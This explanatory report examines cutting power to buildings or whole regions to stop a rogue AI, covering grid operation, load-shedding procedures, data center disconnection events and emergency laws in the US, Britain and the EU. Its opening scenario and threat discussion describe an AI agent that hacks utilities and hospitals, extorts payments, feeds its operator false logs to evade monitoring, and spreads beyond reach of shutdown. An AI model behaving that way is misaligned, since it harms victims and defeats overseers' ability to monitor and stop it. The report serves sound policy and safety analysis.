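# Cutting power to whole regions to stop AI: what it would involve and what large blackouts have cost

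## The proposal and how an electric grid works

Cutting the electricity supply is one proposed last resort against an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has escaped human control. AI systems run on computer chips, many of them in data centers, and the chips stop working without power. The proposal ranges from disconnecting a single building to switching off a whole region, including its hospitals and water pumps, in order to reach machines that nobody can switch off one by one. No government has cut a region's power for this purpose.

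*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes a scenario in which officials might consider a power cut. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the resulting agent (a program that takes actions by itself instead of only answering questions) breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer cannot step in, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Nobody can revoke the agent's passwords and accounts either, because no complete list of them exists.

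That agent is at one identifiable site. In a harder case, investigators trace the agent to one metropolitan region, where it runs on rented machines at perhaps a dozen sites, and they have firm addresses for only some of them. One operator disputes the evidence, another trusts the false logs, and several do not answer the phone. The officials can still reach the companies that run the region's electricity network, and they have to decide whether to ask for a power cut and which customers it should affect.

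### One building or a whole region

Facility disconnection means cutting power to one site, such as a data center, while its neighbours still have power. Regional disconnection means cutting power to every customer in an area when only some of them are the targets.

Neither is what news reports usually mean by an AI "kill switch". According to DW, the US bill of that name would have the AI company disable or throttle its own system, with no physical switch involved. Companies can also turn off individual servers, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them. Power cuts are discussed as the last in a longer series of responses, for when measures like these have failed.

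Texas already allows facility disconnection to protect its grid. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, data centers and other large non-critical users on the state's transmission grid must accept cuts when the grid runs short of power, Utility Dive reported. The law lets the grid operator, which balances supply and demand on the high-voltage network, disconnect them remotely, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. Disconnecting a data center to stop AI would involve the same physical act.

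A data center disconnected from the grid can keep running on backup batteries and generators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes unplugging a data center as cutting both its primary supply and its backup power. It also warns that this could harm anyone else who runs important computing in the same building. Backup power is a bigger problem when the cut covers a whole region, because homes lose power at once while a data center with generator fuel keeps running.

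The best reason to consider cutting power to a whole region is that officials may not know where the machines are. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that can run one are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it, as Colgan and colleagues note. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) raises the worse possibility that copies run on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Tracing them all could be effectively impossible.

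Another reason is the number of data centers that could be involved. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) doubts that an incident too big for one data center would be limited to two or three. An AI system that has spread beyond one data center has probably spread widely, so the response would need to be far larger than shutting down a few buildings.

A utility can cut power to a building from outside, without the customer's help. Operators who refuse to shut down or cannot be found are therefore a reason to cut power to a whole region only if the utility cannot single out their sites, or cannot do so fast enough.

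Even the people who raise the option are cautious about it. Barnett and colleagues say that shutting down an AI confined to data centers is fairly straightforward. For an AI that has spread beyond data centers, they list "shutting down parts of the electrical grid" as a subject for research and say it is unclear whether any method would work. Gruetzemacher puts widespread power shutdown in the most severe of three classes of response, to be used only when the threat exceeds the "near certain catastrophic cost" of the shutdown itself. Gruetzemacher also thinks disruption of infrastructure may well have to be indiscriminate, because responders may not know which hardware an AI depends on.

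*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out three conditions for any shutdown to work. People must notice the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. A regional cut makes the third condition harder to meet. It makes the second easier, because a rough location is enough, but the components must still be within reach. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of the points at which someone could halt a running agent, adds that a power cut may corrupt the logs investigators need and does not stop anything the agent has already set in motion outside the system. The argument for regional disconnection therefore applies to a fairly narrow set of cases, in which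 the system has spread too far for site-by-site cuts but has not yet left the region.

### From power plant to customer

Voltage is the electrical push that drives current through a wire, roughly as pressure drives water through a pipe. Generators produce electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Transformers then raise the voltage to between 230,000 and 765,000 volts for the transmission lines that carry the electricity over long distances.

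High voltage reduces the energy lost in transmission. The power a line delivers is its voltage times its current, while the power it loses as heat is the square of the current times the wire's resistance. Raising the voltage from 25,000 to 230,000 volts, a factor of 9.2, cuts the current needed to deliver the same power by the same factor, and cuts the heat lost in the same wire by the square of that factor, about 85.

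Near towns, the lines enter substations, fenced yards of transformers and switches that lower the voltage again. Each substation supplies several feeders, the local lines that serve a neighbourhood or a business district. Small transformers along each feeder lower the voltage to the 120 and 240 volts that American homes use.

How selectively a utility can cut power depends on where its switches are. Some large industrial and commercial customers take power at 12,000 to 115,000 volts, ahead of the neighbourhood network, and a utility can easily disconnect a big data center that has its own connection. To cut power to a rack of servers in an office building with no remote switch, the utility must send a crew or disconnect the whole feeder, which also cuts power to the houses, shops and clinics along it.

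Operators also cannot simply steer electricity away from one customer. Alternating current divides among all available paths, with more flowing where the wires oppose it less, and the Task Force notes that devices to control this flow are too expensive for general use. The network is also much larger than any region an official might want to switch off. The mainland United States and much of Canada share three grids, one for the east, one for the west and one for most of Texas. Each grid connects all its power plants and customers in a single electrical system.

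### Frequency and voltage

Transmission lines store no electricity, so power plants and batteries must supply each unit at the instant someone uses it. Frequency, the number of times per second the alternating current completes a full back-and-forth cycle, shows whether they are keeping up. North American grids run at 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz, and many others run at 50.

Conventional generators are heavy spinning machines, and all those on one grid turn in step. When customers draw more power than the plants put in, the shortfall comes out of the energy of that spinning mass. The machines slow down and the frequency falls. When customers draw too little, the machines speed up and it rises. In the first moments, before any control reacts, the textbook relation is

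rate of change of frequency = normal frequency × imbalance ÷ (2 × H)

where the imbalance is a fraction of the generators' total rating, and H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply that rating from their motion alone. Take a 60-hertz grid with H at 4 seconds that suddenly loses 5 percent of its supply. The frequency starts to fall by 60 × 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.4 hertz per second. Without a response it would pass 59 hertz in under three seconds. Large deviations make turbines vibrate and can damage their blades, so protective equipment acts long before a human could.

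One such action is load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid working. On September 8, 2011, the frequency of the western grid stayed below 60 hertz for about 25 seconds, and then the system automatically shed load in San Diego, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

Grid operators must also balance voltage, which they do more locally than frequency. Motors, transformers and power lines need reactive power, which sustains electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. If nearby equipment supplies too little, voltage sags, which damages motors and can lead to a voltage collapse. Too much voltage breaks through insulation and causes flashovers, which are dangerous arcs of current through the air.

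According to *From Grid to Chip* (2026), suddenly cutting off a data center reduces demand on the grid, which can raise frequency and local voltage, and quickly reconnecting it can lower them. When one data center dropped off PJM, a grid that links 13 states, lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago, 404 Media reported in 2026.

### How an imbalance becomes a blackout

Operators run the grid so that it survives the loss of any single important line or generator. It may not survive a second failure that happens before they have adjusted to the first.

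Suppose a heavily loaded transmission line fails on a hot afternoon. Its power shifts at once to the remaining lines, and the extra current heats them, making them expand and sag. If one sags too close to a tree, current jumps the gap and automatic switches disconnect that line too, which puts still more load on the others. Voltage drops, and generators in different areas begin to fall out of step with one another. The grid may then break into islands, separate patches that each have to balance their own supply and demand. If an island has too little generation, its generators slow down and some customers are disconnected. If it has too much, the generators speed up. When the imbalance is too great, the plants disconnect to prevent damage, and the result is a blackout, the uncontrolled loss of power across a whole area. Restoring power can require a black start, in which plants that can start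 without outside electricity bring the grid back piece by piece.

Regional disconnection would aim to black out an area as an uncontrolled grid failure does, but in a controlled way. Grid operators would have to disconnect customers in blocks and reduce the output of power plants to match. If they disconnected everyone at once, the surplus generation would drive up frequency and voltage, plants would disconnect, and the outage could spread beyond the intended region.

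### Four measures of an outage

The same four quantities recur in studies of past outages, and an invented outage can illustrate them all.

Utilities count outages by customer, meaning by meter rather than by person. The Task Force reported that the North American system serves well over 100 million customers and 283 million people, or fewer than 2.8 people per meter on average. At 2.5 people per meter, an outage that cuts power to 400,000 customers would affect one million people.

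**Duration.** Power comes back in stages, so a single figure can mislead. Suppose 600,000 of the million people wait 10 hours, 300,000 wait 24 hours and 100,000 wait 96 hours. It would be accurate to call this a four-day outage, although the average wait was 22.8 hours.

**Unserved energy** is the electricity customers would have used but did not get, measured in megawatt-hours. Lecture notes from Texas A&M (2020) put average US use, including factories and offices, at 1.4 kilowatts per person around the clock. At that rate, one million people without power for an average of 22.8 hours would miss about 32,000 megawatt-hours. Multiplying by the full 96 hours instead would give about 134,000, more than four times too much. The 1.4 figure is rough. The 2003 blackout cut off an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, or about 1.2 kilowatts per person.

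**Excess deaths** are deaths above the number expected for a given place and season. If a million people would normally see 25 deaths a day, the expected number over four days is 100. If 130 people die, the excess is 30. Even without an outage, a count that averages 100 will often fall anywhere between 80 and 120 by chance, so an excess of 30 would stand out, but a real toll of 10 could easily be missed. The main advantage of this measure over a count of death certificates is that it includes deaths no doctor would attribute to a power cut.

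### The available evidence

None of the evidence comes from a power cut made to stop an AI. Operating rules and statutes show which switches grid operators can open and on whose order. Scenario studies show how people reason about the decision. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports one exercise in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to recommend a US response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such exercises can expose confusion over who is in charge, but they cannot test how a grid or a hospital would hold up. The evidence on that comes from investigations of past blackouts, mortality studies, cost estimates and reports from places that went without power for weeks.

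Those outages had other causes, such as equipment failure, storms, fuel shortages and war. A storm destroys lines that crews must rebuild, whereas an orderly cut would leave the equipment intact and might allow some warning. But it could also last longer. After an ordinary blackout, everyone involved wants the power back as soon as possible. Gruetzemacher argues that responders to a hostile AI should keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because an AI that survives on a dormant machine could start again when the electricity returns. The length of the outage would then depend on how long verification took, which can't be estimated from past blackouts.

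## Operating procedures for disconnecting customers on purpose

Grid operators already disconnect customers when power runs short, under detailed written rules. A government that wanted to black out a region would need the same operators to use the same switches, so the rules are a fair guide to what they could do at short notice.

### From a shortage to an order

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid for most of the state, publishes unusually full procedures. Its *Nodal Operating Guides* (ERCOT, 2026) tie each step mainly to how much reserve capacity can respond quickly when something fails.

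| Stage | Fast reserve falls below | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before an alert | 3,000 megawatts | ERCOT may call on customers who have contracts to cut their use in an emergency |
| Level 1 | 2,500 megawatts | It brings on every available generator and imports what it can from neighbouring grids |
| Level 2 | 2,000 megawatts | It appeals to the public, has utilities lower the voltage on local lines, and interrupts customers that it pays to serve as reserve |
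| Level 3 | 1,500 megawatts | It orders utilities to disconnect customers who never agreed to it |

ERCOT declares the first two levels only if it does not expect the reserve to recover within half an hour, but some steps come sooner. The first item on the control-room checklist that ERCOT (2026) put into effect on September 1 is a media appeal, which comes before any alert. If the frequency settles below 59.5 hertz, ERCOT must go straight to Level 3.

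At Level 3, operators try to restore the reserve to 1,500 megawatts even while homes have no power. Without that reserve, the next generator to fail could bring down the whole grid.

ERCOT orders power cuts in blocks of 100 megawatts and divides the total among the companies that operate the local transmission lines, according to each one's share of peak demand, but it does not choose which streets lose power. If it orders a cut of 1,000 megawatts, a company with 20 percent of peak demand must cut 200. If a typical feeder carries 8 megawatts, the local utilities do this by opening the switches on 25 feeders. They have 30 minutes to switch feeders off by remote control, and an hour for any they cannot switch remotely. ERCOT's *ROS Report* (2024), which explains the reasons for these rules, calls it crucial that utilities shed load in the way the system operators expect.

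Power returns in the reverse order. Households come back first, and ERCOT releases the customers under contract only after every involuntary cut has ended.

Other American operators follow much the same sequence. MISO's *Operating Procedures* (2022), for a grid in the middle of the country, put public appeals and demand programmes before involuntary cuts and rolling outages. According to the training course *Emergency Procedures*, PJM, which runs the 13-state grid, must have every generator running and every interruptible contract used up before it disconnects customers involuntarily.

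Texas and PJM have both recently added steps for large loads that relieve the grid but would be of little use against an AI, because a data center that switches to its own generators keeps computing. At Level 2, ERCOT can now instruct certain large customers that share a site with a power plant to use less electricity or switch to their backup generators, which frees the plant's output for everyone else. PJM requires large loads to be ready to move to backup generators within 15 minutes, according to the American Public Power Association.

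### Automatic shedding

Operators need minutes to cut power manually, but after a large enough failure they may have only seconds. Utilities therefore install relays, devices that measure the frequency at a substation and automatically disconnect feeders when it falls too low. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids, describes this automatic disconnection as a last resort in its standard *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*.

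In Texas, such relays must cover at least 25 percent of demand at all times. When the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz, they disconnect at least 5 percent of demand. The total rises to 15 percent at 58.9 hertz and 25 percent at 58.5. Each relay's delay can be no more than 30 cycles, or half a second, and the switching may take another 10 cycles. A revised table, which ERCOT scheduled for no earlier than October 1, 2026, replaces these three steps with five steps of 5 percent each.

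ERCOT tells utilities to keep the feeders they use for manual cuts separate, as far as possible, from the feeders with relays that disconnect them automatically. For example, a utility might have 1,000 megawatts of demand, with 250 of it on feeders with relays, when ERCOT orders it to shed 200 megawatts manually. If it cuts other feeders, 800 megawatts of demand remain and the relays still cover 250 of them, or 31 percent. If it cuts feeders with relays, the relays cover only 50 of the remaining 800 megawatts, or about 6 percent. The grid would lose most of this automatic protection during a shortage, when it is most likely to need it.

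### Which feeders, and for how long

Utilities also try to spare feeders that serve critical customers. The Texas regulator's *Critical Natural Gas Guidance* lets each utility define its own classes of critical load, with public safety as the main consideration. ERCOT's priorities for restoring power after a blackout suggest who usually qualifies: military sites, police, communications, and facilities that affect public health, which could include hospitals and waterworks. In Australia, each state has a schedule that lists sensitive loads and sets the order in which the national operator may cut and restore supply, according to AEMO's *Manual Load Shedding Standard* (2019).

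Gas compressors also need protection because they push fuel through the pipelines to gas-fired power plants. A utility that cuts power to a compressor may shut down a generator and make its own shortage worse. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity in the US, approved a standard on this in its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP–011–4 and TOP–002–5*. Texas RE's *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance* explains that companies that operate transmission lines must now consider how load shedding would affect such gas facilities.

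Utilities protect whole feeders rather than individual buildings, so keeping a hospital's feeder on also keeps power on for the shops and offices along it, including any servers inside them. This protection is not guaranteed, since ERCOT asks utilities only to "minimize overlap" between critical feeders and the ones they plan to cut.

Protected feeders shrink the pool available for rolling outages. Suppose the utility with 1,000 megawatts sets aside 250 for automatic shedding and another 350 for critical customers. That leaves 400 megawatts to rotate. The share of the time each of those customers spends without power is

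share of time off = megawatts to be shed ÷ megawatts in the pool

If a utility can rotate outages among customers who use 400 megawatts in total, an order to cut 100 megawatts leaves each group without power a quarter of the time, for example two hours in every eight. An order to cut 200 megawatts leaves each group without power half the time. At 400 megawatts, every group is off and rotation stops because the utility has no other customers it can disconnect instead. The same households stay without power until the shortage eases, while others a street away may never lose it. Texas utilities reached this point in February 2021.

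If ERCOT orders further cuts after the utility has used up its pool of feeders for manual disconnection, the utility has to use feeders it had set aside. ERCOT allows it to use feeders from the last stages of the automatic scheme, even if the relays then cover less than 25 percent of demand.

### Why emptying a region is a different act

In a shortage, operators disconnect only enough customers to close the gap between supply and demand. Disconnecting a whole region to stop AI has no such limit. The grid is in balance beforehand, so every megawatt of demand that operators disconnect creates a surplus that they must remove somewhere else.

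ERCOT requires utilities to disperse the feeders with relays across Texas as far as possible, so that no single area bears too much of the impact, and it divides manual cuts among companies across the state. To black out a whole region, officials would instead have to disconnect every feeder there, including the critical ones. If they spared the critical feeders, they would leave power on at sites they might need to cut off.

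Grid operators sometimes shed load in one place, for example to relieve an overloaded line. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) confirms that they can do this on their own authority. Such a cut lasts until the line is back within its limit. ERCOT's stated goal in an emergency is the "maximum possible continuity of service", and grid operators have no published routine for switching off a whole region and keeping it off.

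Grid operators could probably improvise a procedure for cutting power to a whole region, because the remote-controlled switches exist and utilities know which feeders serve which streets. But someone would have to work out the order of the cuts, decide what to do about power plants inside the boundary, and find crews for the feeders without remote control. Nuclear plants would need special care, because their cooling systems need electricity even after the reactor shuts down. ERCOT ranks supply to nuclear plants above every other goal in an emergency.

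### A worked example

Imagine a separate 60-hertz grid, about the size of a large American state's, with 50,000 megawatts of demand and generators rated at the same total. Officials want to switch off a region that uses 5,000 megawatts. Suppose for now that the region contains no power plants.

If all 5,000 megawatts of demand disappeared at once, the plants would be producing 10 percent too much. With the inertia constant H at 4 seconds, the formula from the previous section gives 60 × 0.10 ÷ 8, so the frequency would begin to rise by 0.75 hertz per second. Without any response, it would pass 60.6 hertz in 0.8 seconds. ERCOT requires conventional plants to stay connected for at least nine minutes between 60.6 and 61.6 hertz, but allows them to disconnect immediately at 61.8 hertz or above. Real plants would start to reduce their output within seconds, so the frequency would not keep climbing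 at that rate. But some plants might disconnect to protect themselves and turn the surplus into a shortage, which would set off automatic shedding among customers outside the region. The relays on feeders can't correct the surplus because they can only remove demand.

If the operators instead disconnected customers in 20 blocks of 250 megawatts, each cut would initially raise the grid's frequency by only about 0.04 hertz per second, which the plants could absorb. With five minutes between blocks to let the plants settle, the whole process would take a little over an hour and a half.

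Now suppose the region has power plants that produce 7,000 megawatts. If they go off along with the customers, the rest of the grid loses 7,000 megawatts of supply but only 5,000 of demand, leaving it 2,000 megawatts short. Operators must either find that power elsewhere before they start the cut or disconnect people outside the region as well. Where the boundary runs determines whether a regional cut leaves everyone else with too much electricity or too little.

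Voltage would also rise around the region because the lines would carry less power, and operators would switch equipment at nearby substations to lower it. This is routine work, but they would have to keep pace with the cuts.

### When data centers drop off together

Grid operators have some experience of suddenly losing thousands of megawatts of demand, because large groups of data centers have begun to disconnect from the grid at once. Their owners set the equipment to switch to backup power at the first sign of trouble on the grid.

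On July 10, 2024, a piece of protective equipment failed on a 230,000-volt line in the eastern US. Automatic switches tried repeatedly to restore the line, causing six brief voltage dips over 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data center demand dropped off the grid, though no utility had disconnected it. NERC's *Incident Review* (2025) traced most of the loss to a counting rule in the data centers' controls. After three dips within a minute, a site typically switches to backup power and stays on it until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts dropped off at the third dip and did not return for hours.

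The effect on the grid was mild. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. Voltage reached 7 percent above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitors, which support voltage.

A much larger loss followed on July 22, 2026, when a line failed in Northern Virginia. PJM reported that 2,970 megawatts of data center load disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Demand on PJM's system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. Its operators ordered power plants to reduce output and brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes.

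These events suggest that a very large grid can absorb the sudden loss of a few thousand megawatts of demand. They are weaker evidence that it could absorb the loss of a whole region. The loss in July 2026 was under 4 percent of PJM's demand, and PJM is only one part of the eastern grid, so a cut of the same size on the smaller Texas grid would have had a much larger effect on frequency. The second wave also suggests that when a regional cut raises the voltage, demand outside the boundary may disconnect as well.

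In both events the data centers switched to backup power, as designed, so losing grid power would not have stopped an AI running in them.

### The guidance that followed

NERC first issued recommendations in a September 2025 alert. The replies showed that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing loads. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a stronger alert, *Essential Action to Industry*, with seven actions. Several address gaps in what utilities knew: they should obtain accurate electrical models of each data center, study what would happen if many disconnected at once, and install recorders that capture how each site behaves in a disturbance.

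The last of the seven actions, which matters most for facility disconnection, is for grid operators to set up direct communication with large computing sites so that they can give them instructions by voice or through control systems. Those contacts would help an official who needed to reach a dozen data centers in one night. Companies had to report on their progress by August 3, but the alert is not binding, and they face no penalty for ignoring the actions. NERC noted in its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* that the load losses happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

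On July 16, 2026, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit by December 31 a first set of enforceable standards for computing loads. PJM expects the most relevant requirement, that data centers stay connected through minor disturbances, to come in 2027 rather than in that first set.

Texas acted sooner. ERCOT requires new large computing sites to stay connected while the frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz, and for about five minutes when it is somewhat outside that range, although many sites that existed or had signed agreements by November 14, 2025 are exempt. If a site fails to do so and ERCOT judges it an imminent risk to the grid, ERCOT may require it to disconnect and stay disconnected until the owner shows that it can comply. This test before reconnection is much like the verification Gruetzemacher wants for a hostile AI, but it covers only how the site behaves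 as an electrical load.

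## Laws on who may order the power off

Most emergency electricity laws were written for shortages, and few of them are broad enough to allow cutting off customers to stop an AI when the grid is working normally.

### Federal emergency powers in the United States

Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935, the Secretary of Energy can issue emergency orders to the electricity industry, without notice or a hearing, when the United States is at war or the Secretary finds that an emergency exists. The emergency can be caused by a sudden rise in demand, by a shortage of electricity, power plants, power lines, or fuel or water for generation, or by "other causes". The Secretary can then require temporary connections between facilities and whatever generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity would best meet the emergency. The section sets no general time limit, but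 an order that conflicts with an environmental law expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it.

An AI attack on banks might count as one of the "other causes". But courts usually read a catch-all phrase in light of the items listed before it, and those items all concern a lack of electricity. The Energy Department's regulations also define an emergency as an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy.

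The remedies fit even less well, because the Secretary can only require that power be produced or moved around. A government lawyer could argue that the authority to direct delivery includes the authority to direct electricity away from one customer and towards others. That argument would be respectable in a shortage, but it is weak when there is enough electricity for everybody.

Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, looks more promising because it deals with attacks. The President must first declare in writing a "grid security emergency", which means that a cyberattack, physical attack, electromagnetic pulse or solar storm is seriously harming the reliability of the high-voltage grid, or is about to. The Secretary may then order any emergency measures he or she judges necessary to protect or restore that reliability. Each order expires after 15 days, and the Secretary can reissue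 it for up to 15 more if the President confirms in writing that the need continues. The orders can bind any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure, and a data center connected directly to the transmission grid might well count as a user.

The rogue agent in the opening scenario breaks into both utilities and hospitals. If it threatened the control systems of the high-voltage grid, the Secretary could plausibly order its data center disconnected under section 215A. The section requires a "malicious act", and lawyers might dispute whether an attack that no human intended qualifies. If the agent only extorted money from hospitals, the section would not apply, even if many patients were at risk. Section 215A also excludes local distribution lines, so an order would have a stronger legal basis for switches at transmission substations than for neighbourhood feeders.

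### Orders that moved data centers to generators

The Energy Department has already used emergency orders to take data centers off the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, it told data centers on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). A second order, in October, again let grid operators move large loads to backup power. Such orders fall well within section 202(c) because they free up electricity for other customers.

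They do nothing to stop the computers, which run on batteries until the generators take over.

Section 202(c) may even help a data center run longer. Air-quality permits commonly limit how many hours diesel generators can run, but section 202(c) protects a company from penalties if it has to break an environmental rule to obey an order. To stop an AI, officials would need an order that covered the generators as well as the grid supply, and nothing in section 202(c) plainly authorises such an order.

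### Federal and state authority over large customers

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, and leaves local distribution and retail sales to the states. A data center that buys its power from the local utility is a retail customer, however large it is, so the states regulate that sale.

That division helped defeat a PJM plan to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan, including the proposed interim service and the "bring your own new capacity" rules. FERC found that the curtailment plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*.

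PJM lost even though its reason concerned the grid, so it would have a harder time claiming authority to disconnect a data center because of the software inside. The decision is limited as a precedent because it concerned standing terms of service and did not affect PJM's ordinary power to order load shedding in an emergency. PJM and other operators filed new proposals on November 16. Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) describes PJM's proposal as a single one-year review of requests from large loads and new power plants, which concerns how customers join the grid.

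Texas could more easily set rules for curtailing large loads in a single statute, because its grid is largely separate from the others and FERC does not regulate most of its electricity sales. That statute, Senate Bill 6 of 2025, sets standards for loads of 75 megawatts or more, unless the state regulator chooses a lower threshold. If a large load connects to the transmission grid after December 31, 2025, the utility must have equipment in place to curtail it before service begins, but this requirement does not cover data centers that connected earlier.

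Texas therefore has the switches, a law requiring their installation and a clear chain of command. But the switches can be used only during a shortage so severe that ERCOT is already cutting off other customers. With a few lines of law, the legislature could also allow their use in an AI emergency and cover backup generators. This may be the shortest legal route to disconnecting a facility in the United States.

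### Governors, utilities and judges

State emergency laws cover emergencies with a much wider range of causes. Texas law defines a disaster to include a "cybersecurity event", and after declaring a disaster, the governor may commandeer private property to deal with it, subject to compensation rules. California's governor has a similar power, and the state must pay the reasonable value of what it takes. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the governor can control and allocate the distribution of goods, services and resources in an emergency.

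A governor may therefore have a stronger legal claim than the Secretary of Energy to order a regional power cut for a reason unrelated to the grid, but that claim is weaker if the cut extends beyond the state. Virginia's governor has no authority over PJM's operations in other states, and a federal court might block a state order that disrupted interstate transmission. The governor of Texas would face fewer of these problems.

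Utilities have some authority of their own to cut power under their tariffs, the terms of service that regulators approve. The standard Texas tariff for companies that deliver electricity allows them to interrupt service when, in their sole judgment, this will "lessen or remove possible danger to life or property". This ordinarily applies to fallen lines and burning buildings, but the wording is broad enough to include a dangerous AI. It might give a willing utility some legal justification for disconnecting one building at the government's request. But a utility cannot check what an AI is doing, and its lawyers would probably want an order from somebody else.

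A court could order the power off. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days and can usually be extended once. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court let a judge require a phone company to help the FBI with surveillance under the All Writs Act of 1789. A judge might use the same law to make a utility cut power to one building, since doing so is not much of a burden.

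A court seems unlikely to order a blackout of a whole region. The Fourth Amendment requires a search or seizure warrant to describe the particular place and things involved. An order to black out a million people to reach machines at unknown addresses would be far from that specific.

### Emergency powers in Britain and the European Union

British ministers also have powers designed for shortages. Under the Energy Act 1976, they can regulate or prohibit the supply and use of electricity after a formal declaration of an emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies. Section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 lets them direct an electricity company to do, or not do, a particular thing to mitigate a civil emergency, which the Act defines as an emergency likely to disrupt electricity supplies.

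The Electricity Supply Emergency Code sets out how these powers would be used. It divides customers into 18 blocks, which lose power in turn for three hours at a time, except at protected sites.

Britain also has a broader law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, including through disruption to money, food, water, communications or health services. If an AI crippled banks or hospitals, that would qualify. Ministers could then make emergency regulations on almost any subject, as long as the need was urgent, existing law might not be enough and the measures were proportionate. The regulations would expire after 30 days, or sooner if both Houses of Parliament did not approve them within seven days of receiving them.

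British ministers could probably order a regional disconnection under this Act, a power that US federal electricity law does not provide. Showing that the order was proportionate would be harder, because the Act counts disruption to the energy supply among the harms that make an event an emergency, and ministers would be causing one such emergency to end another.

European Union rules resemble the shortage laws. A 2019 regulation requires each member state to have a plan for electricity crises and allows measures such as forced disconnection only as a last resort, after market measures have failed. A 2017 code lets grid operators disconnect customers to stop a grid emergency from spreading. National security remains the member states' responsibility, so the authority to cut power for any other reason depends on each country's law. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to order the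 provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict it or withdraw it from the market, but such an order does not bind utilities.

### The 2026 proposals for an AI shutdown power

Legislators in Washington and London both proposed in 2026 to let a minister or cabinet secretary order an AI shutdown. Neither proposal mentions cutting the electricity supply.

In the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding new clause 12 to a cybersecurity bill. The clause's text is in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

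| | AI Kill Switch Act | New clause 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of State |
| Trigger | An AI resists a shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, pursues a goal nobody intended, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI helped to compromise an important computer network, and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
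| Who must obey | Companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from the AI | Data center operators |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order | A criminal offence for failing to meet the duties to prepare |
| Review | The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but must obey meanwhile; it can also go to a federal appeals court | A report to Parliament within seven days; in some cases, the High Court |
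| Compensation | None | The High Court can award it in some cases |

The American bill would probably not apply to the agent in the opening scenario. The firm that runs the agent is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from it, and the developer, which may well earn that much, cannot control it. Homeland Security would have to update its definition of covered companies every year and could widen it, but not in the middle of an emergency. The bill would also give the department no authority over utilities or data center landlords.

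*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes two other House bills, both on oversight. The FRONTIER Act would require risk-management plans and continuing assessments of the most advanced models. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities or incidents to the Commerce Department. When Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Congress had not agreed on any federal framework for AI, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

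New clause 12 is closer to a power cut because it applies to the building. A data center that switched to its generators and kept computing would not count as shut down. Operators would also have to install whatever equipment a shutdown requires, keep a secure line open to the minister, hold regular drills and complete a review before restarting. In an emergency, the secure line and the drills might be more useful than the legal power itself.

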